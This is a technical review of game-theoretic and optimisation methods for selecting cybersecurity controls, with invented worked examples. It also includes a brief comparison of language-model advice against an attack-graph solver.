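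In their 2026 paper, Léveillé and Jaskolka claim instead that nobody had developed an automated game-theoretic method. This is wrong too, because Panaousis and colleagues solved their games with a Python program and Fielder and colleagues built a decision support tool. Neither of Léveillé and Jaskolka's papers discusses this work.

The earlier games need a number for the damage each attack would do and another for how serious the threat is, whereas Léveillé and Jaskolka's method only requires the analyst to rate the controls and rank the attacker's objectives. The advantage of the earlier games is that the attacker actually makes a choice.

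### Control games

Panaousis and colleagues start with a separate game for each control, called a control game. The defender chooses how strictly to run the control, from level 0 (not at all) to level 4. For vulnerability scanning, the levels range from infrequent scans to real-time ones.

The attacker chooses a target, which is a vulnerability at a particular depth in the network. There are three depths: an outer zone reachable from the internet, a middle layer, and a private network with the most sensitive data. A SQL injection flaw therefore gives the attacker up to three targets. As in the 2017 test of uncertain ratings, the expected damage from an attack is impact × threat × (1 − effectiveness).

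Impact depends on the depth and covers lost data, disrupted business and harm to the firm's reputation. Threat depends on the vulnerability, including how widespread it is and how often attackers exploit it. The defender's total loss also includes the control's indirect costs, such as slower systems and annoyed staff, so the strictest level of a control isn't always best.

Suppose impact times threat is 10 for each of two targets, A and B. Basic scanning has an effectiveness of 0.4 at A and 0.6 at B. Strict scanning raises the figure for A to 0.8 but does nothing more for B, and it slows the firm's systems enough to add 1 to the loss. With these invented numbers, the defender's losses are:

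| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scanning | 6 | 4 |
| Strict scanning | 3 | 5 |

The worst loss is 6 with basic scanning and 5 with strict scanning. If the defender uses strict scanning with probability *s*, an attack on A causes an average loss of 6 − 3*s*, and an attack on B causes 4 + *s*. These losses are equal at *s* = 0.5, where both are 4.5, so an even mixture is better than either level alone.

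The game still works as zero-sum even though the attacker gains nothing when the firm's systems slow down. The firm loses the same amount from the slowdown whichever target the attacker picks, so the slowdown doesn't affect that choice. Fielder and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who can sell stolen data for only a tenth of its value to the firm still prefers the same targets.

### A mixture as shares of devices

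A firm can't install half a control, so Panaousis and colleagues suggest treating each probability as a share of the firm's devices. In their example, the solution for a scanning control gives level 4 a probability of 0.3 and level 2 a probability of 0.7. The firm would run real-time scans on the most important 30% of its devices and regular scans on the rest.

This is more practical than a lottery, but it changes the game, because the equilibrium assumes that the attacker doesn't know which level protects a given device. In the invented example, an attacker who can find the half of the devices with basic scanning can attack A on one of them and do 6 units of damage, as if the firm had no strict scanning.

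Panaousis and colleagues reason the same way elsewhere. They assume a control deals with every occurrence of a vulnerability at a given depth, because otherwise the system would be no safer than its weakest point. The device reading is therefore most convincing when the lightly protected devices hold little of value, or when an attacker can't tell them apart from the others.

### From single controls to a whole budget

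In the second stage, the researchers choose among controls. For each control, they solve five games, the first with only level 0 available, the second with levels 0 and 1, and so on up to level 4. The solution to each game is a plan with its own cost. For account monitoring, the five plans cost 0, 9.7, 9.8, 10.7 and 12.4, on a scale where running every control at its highest level costs 100.

A knapsack program then picks one plan for each control within the budget. For each possible set of plans, it finds the target with the highest expected damage, which the researchers call the weakest target. It chooses the set where that damage is lowest, whereas a standard knapsack program would choose the set with the most total protection. If several sets tie, it picks the cheapest.

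Their case study is a firm of about 30 people with 6 possible controls and 12 vulnerabilities. With a budget of 17, the program recommends three controls:

- vulnerability scanning and patching at the lowest level, for about 1.7
- regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, for about 8.3
- basic data loss prevention, for about 6.0.

Half the money goes on penetration tests, which address 10 of the 12 vulnerabilities. The firm could test less often and use the savings to buy a password manager, but this would strengthen its defence against three vulnerabilities and weaken it against eight. If it dropped the tests entirely and bought malware protection, two vulnerabilities would have no defence. A rule that protects the weakest target favours controls with wide coverage, even if others are stronger against particular attacks.

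The knapsack adds the plans' effects on each target, whereas Léveillé and Jaskolka multiply the gaps that controls leave. With simple addition, two controls rated 0.5 would give complete protection instead of the 0.75 that multiplying gives. Panaousis and colleagues scale the values so that no total exceeds 1, but a control's value can then depend on which other controls are on the list. The sum also ignores overlap, so a second control adds as much as it would alone.

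### One large game or many small ones

In 2016, Fielder and colleagues compared this two-stage method, which they call the hybrid, with two alternatives. They used 7 controls and 13 vulnerabilities in a network with three depths, and judged each method by the damage at the weakest target.

- The full game puts everything into one table. Each row sets a level for every control at once, and the table includes only the rows that the firm can afford.
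- The hybrid solves a game for each control, then combines the solutions with a knapsack.
- The pure knapsack skips the mixtures and chooses one definite level for each control.

The full game generally gave the best protection at low budgets, which makes sense because it considers all the controls together. The hybrid optimizes each control as though the firm had no others, so it may spend effort on a target that another control already protects. The hybrid was occasionally better than the pure knapsack, because a mixture of levels can cost less than the next level up and leave money for other controls.

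At higher budgets, all three methods settled at a similar level of damage. They added no more controls because the lost performance and morale would outweigh the damage prevented. Without indirect costs, a stricter level's only drawback is its price, so mixing levels has no benefit and the hybrid gives the same answer as the pure knapsack.

Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues had expected the full game to perform worse. In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015), they argued that a single game with every control gives poor security guarantees and is unsuitable for investment decisions.

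Its lead at low budgets helps only if the firm can carry out the solution, which may mix several whole packages of controls. Fielder and colleagues worry that staff could get such a plan wrong and leave the firm less protected than a simpler plan would. The pure knapsack may be the better choice for a small firm because it sets each control at one level.

### Agreement with Cyber Essentials

The full game also becomes too large to solve. In Fielder and colleagues' second case, which has 27 controls and 36 attacks, it would have about 10^15 rows. So they used the hybrid instead and searched for the best plan with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters good solutions. The algorithm is much faster than checking every plan, but it may not find the best one.

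They compared the results with the five controls in the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme. The smallest budget, 3 units, was just enough to buy all five at the lowest level. The program instead left out user access control, selected higher levels of patching and network firewalls, kept the other two controls, and added a cheap incident response policy. With 8 units it covered all five, and with 16 it added yearly staff training and replaced intrusion detection with intrusion prevention.

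This is weak evidence for the tool, though Fielder and colleagues present it as a step towards validation. Four of the Cyber Essentials controls (patching, firewalls, malware protection and secure configuration) together cover every vulnerability in the case study to some degree, so a method that protects the weakest target would almost have to choose them, even if its game captured nothing about attackers. The researchers also decided which controls work against which attacks, and they modelled the same kind of attacker as the government guidance, someone who uses widely available tools against known flaws.

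Even perfect agreement would show only that the tool reproduces expert opinion, which can be wrong. A better test would use ratings from people who hadn't seen the guidance, then compare firms that followed the tool's advice with similar firms that didn't.

The results also depend heavily on indirect costs. When the researchers cut these costs to a tenth of their original values under the largest budget, the program added penetration tests and lists of approved applications and websites. Analysts using this method should therefore vary the indirect costs before the technical ratings, because the indirect costs are probably harder to estimate.

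### Several types of attacker

Control games have one kind of attacker, who wants to do as much damage as possible. A Bayesian Stackelberg game has several types of attacker, each with its own goals and a probability of being the one the defender faces. The defender chooses the defence with the best average result across the types, given how each type would respond to it.

This would give Firebird's analyst a single recommendation that covers several attacker profiles. Suppose one type of attacker targets only the database and another only the interface. Each can see the installed controls and attacks either confidentiality or integrity, whichever the controls protect less.

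| | Database attacker | Interface attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Combo 4 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| Combo 5 | 0.95 | 0.872 |

If the database attacker has probability *p*, Combo 5 gains 0.05*p* over Combo 4 and loses 0.003(1 − *p*), so it is better when *p* is above about 6%. Combo 4 is the maximin choice because maximin does not weight attacks by their probability, but an analyst who thinks there is even a one in ten chance of a database attacker should choose Combo 5.

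This partly answers Léveillé and Jaskolka's objection that nobody can supply realistic probabilities, because the analyst only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 6%. The objection is stronger when the threshold is close to the analyst's best guess, or when there are so many types that no simple threshold exists.

*Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016) gives a larger example of the inputs, for a web application that keeps switching between configurations to confuse attackers. The model has three types of attacker: an unskilled one with a probability of 0.15 and 34 possible attacks, a database specialist with 0.35 and 269 attacks, and a general hacker with 0.5 and 48 attacks. The best strategy didn't need all the available configurations. An organisation choosing controls would have to estimate its own probabilities, and few keep the incident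 records to do so.

The types can also represent how far an attacker has already got into the network, rather than the attacker's motives. Zhang and Malacaria (2021), in *Bayesian Stackelberg games for cyber-security decision support*, study a defender who doesn't know this. Their system first chooses preventive controls. If an attack begins, it estimates where the attacker might be and chooses further controls to stop the attack from spreading. This suits an organisation that can change its defences quickly, whereas Firebird's department is making a single purchase.

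Most of the newer Bayesian Stackelberg models also address decisions other than which controls to select. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) places honeypots (decoy machines that lure attackers) and notes that large networks with several attackers remain difficult. Kassem, Rifà Pous and Garcia-Alfaro use *MT2M* to decide when to move services around a network. In simulations, it matched the security of older methods at up to 15% lower cost, but it assumes a single adversary.

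Shen, He and Zhang come closer to the analyst's problem in *Simulation-Informed Bayesian Stackelberg Defense for Multi-Stage Cyber Attacks* (August 2026). Their defender must commit to a strategy before knowing the attacker's type, and uses simulated attacks to update the probability of each type over five stages. Each player has five actions to choose from at each stage. They tested the method on a simulated network of only 10 nodes, a much smaller problem than choosing among Ravenclaw's 47 controls.

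### Choosing controls along attack routes

Attack graphs show how an attacker can get from one part of a system to another, which none of the games so far does. *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs* (Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria, 2019) introduced the attack-graph model that Zhang and Malacaria later tested with uncertain ratings. "Min-max" means that the defender minimises the attacker's highest chance of reaching the target by any single route.

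Zhang and Malacaria illustrate the model with a small network. An attacker can reach a database directly, through a router, through a workstation, or through the router and then the workstation. Without controls, every step succeeds. Controls 1 to 4 multiply the chance of success on the steps they protect by 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, so control 4 is the strongest. The budget covers two controls.

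Control 3 is essential because it is the only one on the direct route. Adding control 4, which has the best rating on the list, would leave the route through the router open, and the attacker would succeed every time. Adding control 1 would cover both the router and the workstation routes and leave the attacker a 40% chance of success, while adding control 2 would leave a 50% chance. The best purchase is therefore controls 1 and 3.

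Large networks have far too many routes to compare like this. Khouzani and colleagues make the problem manageable in three steps:

1. They take logarithms, so that the probabilities along a route add up instead of multiplying.
2. They write the attacker's search for the best route as a linear program.
3. They replace that program with its dual, a matching minimisation problem with the same answer. Both players are then minimising the same quantity, so a standard solver can handle the two problems as one.

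The solver typically finds the best set of controls for a graph of 20,000 nodes in less than four minutes. Zhang and Malacaria report that the defender had 37 controls to choose from in these tests, fewer than CSAT's limit of 50 optional controls. But the graph represents the system in far more detail than a matrix with 21 columns.

The model can also allow for two controls that overlap. The analyst enters the pair as a third option, alongside each control alone, and gives it its own effectiveness. The solver may then select at most one of the three. Firebird's analyst could use this for access enforcement and least privilege. With 47 candidate controls there are 1,081 pairs, so an analyst would do this only for pairs that obviously overlap.

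Léveillé and Jaskolka describe their 2026 work as the first to automate control selection with dependencies between controls. Their rules specifying that one control requires another may be new in this field, but the attack-graph model already handled controls that affect each other's performance.

Building an attack graph takes a lot of work because the analyst has to know how the parts of the system connect, which steps an attacker could take, and which control affects each step. Queen Mary University of London's *CySecTool* lets the analyst draw the graph, enter the numbers and calculate the best set of controls, but it doesn't find the attack routes. Missing a route is especially dangerous here because the solver won't allocate any of the budget to blocking it.

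### Attackers who change route or give up

In Khouzani and colleagues' model, the attacker picks one route and either succeeds or fails. A real attacker who fails might try another. If two independent routes each offer a 40% chance of success, the risk in the model is 40%, but an attacker who can try both has a chance of 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64%. A second control on the route that already looks safest may therefore be worth more than it is in the model.

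*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) studies attackers who switch routes in this way. Earlier work had an exact solution only for chains of steps that never meet. The new paper covers graphs built by joining smaller graphs one after another or side by side, so routes can split and rejoin.

Attackers may also decide how hard to try. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), the defender commits to a network design and a set of controls, and the attacker chooses a route and an amount of effort. Let *Θ* be the damage per unit of effort on the most vulnerable route, and *g*(*a*) the cost to the attacker of effort *a*. The attacker maximises

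*aΘ* − *g*(*a*).

The attacker's best route is the one with the highest *Θ*, whatever the effort. The attacker then increases the effort until one more unit would cost as much as it gains. If *g*(*a*) = *a*²/2, for example, the best effort is *a* = *Θ* and the expected damage is *Θ*². Halving *Θ* cuts the expected damage to a quarter, because the attacker makes half as much effort and each unit of effort does half as much harm. Firebird's matrix does not include this deterrent effect, so it may undervalue controls that discourage attackers.

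### Asking a language model instead

Researchers can also use attack graphs to check advice from AI language models. Malacaria and Zhang asked several leading models to choose controls in seven scenarios, including ransomware and an attack on a shop's payment terminals, and compared the answers with the solver's. The graphs had 6 to 30 nodes.

When the prompt included the full graph, the models often chose well, but less reliably as the graphs grew more complex. They were worse at judging sets of controls, and ranked a poor set much higher when it was called "optimal", sometimes above much better ones. The models could also write a program that found the best answer, but their programs were too slow for large graphs.

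An analyst can therefore get more dependable help from a language model by asking it to write or run a solver than by asking it to choose a plan. The solver's answer can still be wrong if the graph or the ratings in it are wrong.

### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree breaks down a single attack goal, such as stealing a customer's data, into the steps needed to reach it. Some steps are alternatives and others must all succeed. Defences block particular steps, and the attacker may be able to disable a defence.

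In an example from *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025), the attacker needs both the user's credentials and a decryption key. Phishing, blackmail or either of two software weaknesses would provide the credentials. Training blocks phishing, but no defense blocks blackmail. Software updates block both weaknesses, but the attacker can stop the updates by hijacking the system that directs the firm's internet traffic.

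To see how a firm would use the tree, suppose stealing the key costs the attacker $30,000, phishing $20,000, exploiting a software weakness $50,000, hijacking the updates $60,000 and blackmail $200,000. These prices and those of the defences are invented.

| Defences | Cost to the firm | Cheapest attack | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Phishing and the key | $50,000 |
| Training | $10,000 | Software weakness and the key | $80,000 |
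| Updates | $15,000 | Phishing and the key | $50,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | Hijacking, software weakness and the key | $140,000 |

Updates alone are a waste of money against this attacker, because phishing is still the cheapest way in. The other three rows form a Pareto front, meaning the firm can't make the attack more expensive without spending more itself. Training alone makes the attack unprofitable if the data is worth $70,000 to a criminal, but the firm needs both defences if it is worth $100,000.

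Earlier tree methods mostly put numbers only on the attacker's actions. Copae and colleagues put separate numbers on the defender's actions too, and either side's numbers can stand for cost, time, skill or probability. One of their two algorithms works upwards from the individual steps. The other is for trees where a step or defence appears in several places, as the software updates do here. They tested both on randomly generated trees of up to 325 nodes.

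A tree handles one of Ravenclaw's problems particularly well. It lets the analyst specify that a defence works only when the organisation has both audit records and staff to review them, without merging the two controls or adding extra rules.

However, each defence in the tree either blocks a step completely or does nothing, so the tree can't easily represent a control that stops half of all phishing attempts. Each tree also has a single goal at the top, so Firebird's analyst would need several trees to cover both assets and all their security objectives.

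### Which game fits which problem

Firebird is small, and two of its five threats come from employees who already have access. A graph of attack routes would add little, so the game matrix is a reasonable choice, perhaps with a separate column for each threat. Ravenclaw's sensors, satellite channel, processing system and database form a chain, and an attacker who takes over one part may be able to reach the next. Its analyst would probably learn more from an attack graph, at least for the most valuable targets.

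A small firm that faces mostly off-the-shelf attacks has less need to predict what a particular attacker wants. The control games suit it better, if someone can estimate the indirect costs. If people mainly disagree about who will attack, the analyst can assign a probability to each attacker type and check how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the choice of controls.

| Method | What the analyst enters | Attacker | Dependencies between controls | Largest reported case | Result |
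|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives (Léveillé and Jaskolka) | Ratings, costs, budget and an attacker profile | Fixed list of targets, in order | One control can require another | 50 optional controls in about an hour | One combination per profile, or several if they tie |
| Control games with a knapsack (Fielder and colleagues) | Impact, threat, effectiveness, and direct and indirect costs | Picks the most damaging target | None; effects add up | 27 controls and 36 attacks | A level, or mixture of levels, for each control |
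| Bayesian Stackelberg game (Shen and colleagues) | Attacker types, their probabilities and payoffs | Several types, each with its own best reply | Only if the analyst builds them into the options | 10 nodes and five stages | A defence, often a mixture, with the best average result |
| Min-max on an attack graph (Khouzani and colleagues) | Attack steps, success probabilities, effectiveness, costs and budgets | Takes the route most likely to succeed | A pair can have its own effectiveness | 20,000 nodes in under four minutes | The set of controls with the lowest worst-case risk |
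| Attack-defence tree (Copae and colleagues) | Attack steps, defences, and a cost or other value for each | Takes the cheapest or easiest attack left | A defence can need several controls, and attackers can disable it | 325 nodes | The best achievable protection at each level of spending |

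## Selecting controls by expected loss, multi-objective optimisation or a standard baseline

Most published methods for selecting controls have no opposing player. The analyst estimates how much damage attacks would do, then looks for the controls that prevent the most damage for the money. Léveillé and Jaskolka reject most of these methods for needing probabilities that nobody is likely to know. But their method also keeps the attacker's targets fixed, so it has more in common with these methods than with the control games.

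### Minimising expected loss

*Selecting optimal subset of security controls* (Yevseyeva, Basto-Fernandes and colleagues, 2015) needs four kinds of input: the probability of each threat, the cost of a successful attack, the price of each control, and a survival proportion for each pair of control and threat. A survival proportion of 0.01 means 1 attack in 100 gets past the control, and 1 means the control stops none. The analyst multiplies the survival proportions of several controls to find the proportion of attacks that get past all of them.

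Their formula adds up the losses over every possible set of threats. If the threats occur independently, it simplifies to

expected loss = the sum over all threats *z* of *p*(*z*) × *a*(*z*) × *s*(*z*),

where *p* is the probability of the threat, *a* is the cost of a successful attack and *s* is the product of the selected controls' survival proportions.

That product already appears in Firebird's matrix. A control with effectiveness *e* has a survival proportion of 1 − *e*, so *s* is the gap that a combination leaves. If each column of the matrix stands for one threat, minimising expected loss is the same as maximising the sum of the effectiveness scores, each weighted by *p* × *a*. The two methods combine controls in the same way and differ only in how they weight the columns.

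The next table applies the formula to Firebird's two leading combinations. The probabilities and losses are invented.

| Pair | Chance of an attack in a year | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss with Combo 4 | Expected loss with Combo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: confidentiality | 0.10 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Database: integrity | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Interface: confidentiality | 0.20 | $200,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
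| Interface: integrity | 0.25 | $400,000 | $3,200 | $12,800 |
| Total | | | $33,200 | **$30,300** |

Combo 5 saves $2,900 a year more than Combo 4, assuming the chance of an attack on the interface's integrity is 0.25. Combo 4 would be better if that chance were above about 0.33, and the difference between the two values is well within the error of most such estimates.

Expected loss can also help set the budget. With all four controls, the expected loss falls to $17,560 a year, $12,740 less than with Combo 5. The department can compare that saving with the cost of 6 more units of effort, which it can't do with total effectiveness.

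Yevseyeva and colleagues add two more goals. One is to limit the staff time and computing time that the controls use. The other is to diversify the controls, an idea from finance, where investors spread their money over assets that are unlikely to fall together. A firm that buys controls with different strengths is better prepared for unforeseen attacks. The analyst can ask for the whole range of trade-offs, or set limits on loss, resources and spending and ask for the most diverse portfolio within them.

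The paper reports no test case. Its final equations are flawed because they add up a loss figure for each control selected, so, taken literally, an organisation does best by buying nothing. The follow-up by Yevseyeva, Fernandes and colleagues (2016) avoids this by counting prevented losses as gains. It uses the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure of return per unit of risk, to choose among portfolios, and demonstrates the method on a test case with realistic data.

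### When damage spreads between assets

The calculation above treats each pair separately, but an attack on a server may also stop the payroll. Shahpasand, Shajari and colleagues (2015), in *A comprehensive security control selection model for inter-dependent organizational assets structure*, include such effects as follows:

1. The analyst maps how the assets depend on each other, from business processes down to servers, and estimates how much of an impact each link passes on.
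2. The analyst draws an attack graph with a probability for each step.
3. For each attack path, the model adds the direct impact to the impact passed on, then multiplies the total by the value of the assets and the probability of the path.
4. It credits each control with the share of this risk that the control would block.
5. A knapsack program finds the set of controls that blocks the most risk within the budget.

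In another invented example, an attack on a server does $10,000 of damage to the server and destroys 40% of the value of a payroll process worth $50,000, for a total loss of $30,000. If the attack has a probability of 0.2 and a control blocks half of such attacks, the control is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $3,000. Without the link to payroll, it would seem to be worth only $1,000. Firebird's matrix has no links between its columns, so the analyst would have to allow for such effects in the ratings or the attacker profile.

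The model by Shahpasand and colleagues produces a single set of controls. They use dynamic programming because they think security managers need definite answers more than quick approximate ones. But the answer is exact only for the numbers entered, and they say the model's main limitation is having to estimate how effective each control is. Organisations with little experience of risk management have to take those estimates from reports and simulations.

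### Leaving the trade-off to the decision-maker

A manager may not know the right budget before seeing what different amounts would buy. In *Optimal Security Hardening on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, Dewri, Ray and colleagues therefore minimise cost and damage as separate goals.

In this method, an analyst builds an attack tree from the weaknesses in a network and records which weaknesses each control removes. Each step an attacker might reach gets a damage score, which is the expected number of attacks times a weighted sum of five consequences: lost revenue, downtime, recovery costs, public embarrassment and legal penalties. Each consequence is scored from 0 to 100, so the analyst can add embarrassment to lost revenue without putting a dollar value on embarrassment.

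A genetic algorithm then searches for the Pareto set, the plans that no other plan dominates. The manager can see what each further cut in damage would cost and decide where to stop.

A Pareto set can also contain good compromises that no weighting would select. Suppose three plans score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan's weighted score is always 0.4, while at least one of the others has a weighted score of 0.5 or more. A manager who wants some protection on both goals would choose the third plan.

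Dewri and colleagues also show what can go wrong when the analyst ignores the attacker's choices. Their example has these payoffs for the defender:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Defence 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Defence 1 has the better average, but the attacker gains more from attack 1 whichever defence is in place, so the defender will get 5 from defence 1 and 6 from defence 2. An analyst using Léveillé and Jaskolka's method would choose correctly if the attacker profile named attack 1. Dewri and colleagues also let the two sides' strategies evolve against each other, so only the first part of their work belongs among the methods with no opponent.

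### Simulating the attacker step by step

*Selecting security control portfolios* (Kiesling, Ekelhart and colleagues, 2016) replaces a fixed list of attacks with simulated attackers. The analyst describes the organisation's computers, users and data, rates how critical each asset is, and lists the controls that could be applied to each one. Each attacker has a skill level, a time limit and a starting point, such as an employee's workstation. The attacker picks one action at a time, and each success or failure changes which actions are possible next.

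Kiesling and colleagues take each action's chance of success from the likelihood ratings in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. Other probabilities determine whether a control detects the attack and what the attacker tries next. Léveillé and Jaskolka are therefore mistaken when they single out this method as one that needs no probabilities. They also criticise earlier work for reducing attackers to a list of attacks, which this method does not do.

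The test system was computer-generated, with 30 hosts, 10 servers and 33 staff. Without controls, skilled outsiders reached a sensitive data set in 76% of simulations, and the most effective portfolio cut this to 18%. Unskilled insiders reached it in 38%, and no portfolio cut this below 28%, because they could use tricks such as watching a colleague type a password. The efficient portfolios against these insiders contained no technical controls.

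The search found 92 efficient portfolios against skilled outsiders. The researchers then limited the cost to 6,000, required a detection rate of at least 50%, and kept only portfolios that let fewer than 30% of attacks reach the data. Six remained, including these four:

| Portfolio | Cost | Attacks that reached the data | Attacks that went undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 22% | 48% |
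| 3 | 5,100 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 5,500 | 18% | 30% |
| 6 | 6,000 | 20% | 12% |

The researchers ran 50 simulations per portfolio, so 18% and 22% are 9 and 11 successful attacks. Another 50 runs could easily reverse that order, so the difference doesn't justify spending 1,000 more. The difference in detection is much more convincing, with 24 undetected attacks for portfolio 1 and 6 for portfolio 6.

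The method requires somebody to model the whole system first, and each search then took between 9.5 and 48.7 hours of computing. Three security experts assessed the approach favourably in long interviews, but all three worked at SBA Research, which also employed two of the paper's authors. Their approval doesn't show that the recommended portfolios would stop more real attacks.

### Starting from a standard baseline

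Many organisations start from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for a certain type of system, and adjust it instead of making any of these calculations. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53B, has security baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The choice between them depends mainly on a judgement of how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The organisation rates each kind of loss separately, and the highest rating normally determines the baseline.

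The analyst then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, replacing impractical ones with alternatives, filling in details such as how often to make backups, and adding controls for specific threats. ITSG-33 used profiles for the same purpose, each written for a particular level of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The output is a list of controls with a reason for each change, which an auditor can check.

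A baseline needs no attack probabilities or effectiveness ratings, so the term "probability-free" fits it better than it fits the ranked method. But a baseline doesn't produce a score or take a budget as an input, so if the tailored list costs too much, the analyst still has to decide what to leave out or postpone.

Kiesling, Strauß and Stummer (2012), in *A multi-objective decision support framework for simulation-based security control selection*, consider compliance with standards much better than reacting to each new problem, but object that general advice can't reflect an organisation's systems and threats and may oblige it to follow practices that don't address its risks. Tailoring the standard reduces this problem if the analyst knows what to change.

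The two approaches also work well together. An analyst can treat the essential part of the baseline as mandatory and use the ranked method to spend the rest of the budget. Firebird and Ravenclaw already work this way, since each has mandatory controls.

### Does ranking avoid probabilities?

Léveillé and Jaskolka claim that their method avoids attack probabilities. Users don't enter any, but the method relies on judgements about probability in two places.

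The attacker profile orders the objectives by their "perceived likelihood" of being targeted, so ranking one objective above another means judging it a more probable target, and putting two pairs in the same objective means judging them equally probable. The effectiveness formula also multiplies the controls' gaps as if they were independent probabilities of failure. Yevseyeva and colleagues use the same quantities but call them survival proportions, which makes their meaning more explicit.

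It is fairer to say that an analyst needs to know less to rank objectives than to put numbers on them. An analyst may be confident that criminals would rather steal Firebird's records than alter them, and can rank the two without knowing whether the chance of theft this year is 2% or 20%.

However, the strict selection rule goes beyond what the analyst said. "More likely" could mean 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, and the rule gives the first objective absolute priority in both cases. Ranking by likelihood also leaves out the size of the loss. In the invented example above, the interface's integrity is the most likely target, but the database's confidentiality accounts for twice as much of the expected loss before any controls.

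### What a ranking hides

Firebird's fourth scenario, which ranks the database's integrity above two other pairs, shows how much priority the first objective really needs. Let its weight be *w*, and let the total for the second objective have weight 1 − *w*. Combo 5 leads by 0.05 on the first objective and trails by 0.046 on the second, so it beats Combo 4 if

0.05*w* > 0.046(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is above about 0.48. (The earlier threshold of 0.315 was for an attacker who picks only one of the second objective's two pairs.) Absolute priority is therefore unnecessary here.

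The ranking would lead to the same choice even if the case for Combo 5 were much weaker. The next table changes only the rating of information flow enforcement (AC-4) for the database's integrity.

| Rating of AC-4 | Combo 5's lead on the first objective | Ranked choice | Weight at which Combo 5 overtakes Combo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Medium) | 0.05 | Combo 5 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 (Low) | 0.02 | Combo 5 | 0.70 |
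| 0.01 | 0.001 | Combo 5 | 0.98 |

In the last row, Combo 5 is the right choice only if a point on the first objective is worth at least 46 points on the second. Analysts who use the strict ranking accept this trade-off without noticing, though few would agree to it if asked.

When the number of combinations is finite, a large enough weight on the first objective always reproduces the ranked choice. Any combination that falls short of the best total on the first objective does so by at least *d*, the smallest gap between the best total and any lower one. Its advantage on the second objective is at most some amount *R*, because those totals are also bounded. If the first objective counts more than *R*/*d* times as much as the second, that advantage cannot offset the shortfall. The weight does not affect the order of combinations that tie on the first objective, so the second objective still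 decides between them. With more objectives, the analyst works up from the bottom of the list, giving each objective enough weight to outweigh all those below it.

The argument depends on *d* being greater than zero. If scores could take any value, competing options could be worse by smaller and smaller amounts, and no single weight would be large enough. Even in a finite matrix, the required weight could be about 3,000 to 1 if the gaps were as uneven as those between Ravenclaw's two sample combinations.

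The analyst can check whether the order alone is enough to settle a choice. List the winner's lead over a rival on each objective, in order of priority, and keep a running total. If the total never falls below zero, the winner is at least as good under any weights that respect the order. For two objectives with leads *d*₁ and *d*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the reason is that

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*d*₁ + *w*₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂),

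and neither part of the right-hand side can be negative if *w*₁ is at least as large as *w*₂.

In Scenario 4, the running total is 0.05 and then 0.004. Both values are positive, so the order of the objectives is enough to decide. If AC-4 rates Low, the total is 0.02 and then −0.026, so the analyst also has to consider how much more the first objective matters.

Explicit weights, like those in *Multi-Criteria Selection of Capability-Based Cybersecurity Solutions*, let a colleague see and question that judgement. The weights may still be guesses, and they can seem more precise than the thinking behind them.

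### Cox's criticisms of risk scores

Many organisations rank their risks with a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued, among other criticisms, that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a grid splits likelihood at 0.5 and loss at $50,000. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a loss of $45,000 rates low on both, while a risk with a probability of 0.02 and a loss of $60,000 rates high on loss. The second risk gets a worse colour, although its expected loss is $1,200 and the first's is $20,250. An analyst who ranks Firebird's objectives by such ratings could put the wrong one first.

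In a second paper from 2008, on terrorist attacks, Cox criticised scores that multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. One problem is that threat and vulnerability may be correlated. If half of a firm's servers have a threat and a vulnerability of 0.9 each, and the other half have 0.1 each, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25. But the true average chance of a successful attack is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41.

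The more serious problem is that attackers adapt. Suppose an attacker will hit one of two servers, and either breach would cost $100,000. The attack would succeed 80% of the time on server A and 60% of the time on server B, so the attacker chooses A. The firm spends its budget on A and cuts the attacker's chance there to 10%. The attacker then switches to B, so the risk falls from $80,000 to only $60,000. A model with fixed threat scores would put it at $10,000, because it assumes the attacker still targets A. A fixed attacker profile has the same weakness. Cox recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence, as in a Stackelberg game.

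A matrix is nonetheless quick and easy to explain, and it may be good enough to separate trivial risks from serious ones before a more careful analysis. In the server example, an analyst who recalculated the threat scores after each change would get the right answer, so multiplication isn't itself the mistake. Past frequencies are also a sensible guide to the many attackers who don't adapt to a particular victim. Someone who sends the same phishing message to a million addresses won't study one firm's defences.

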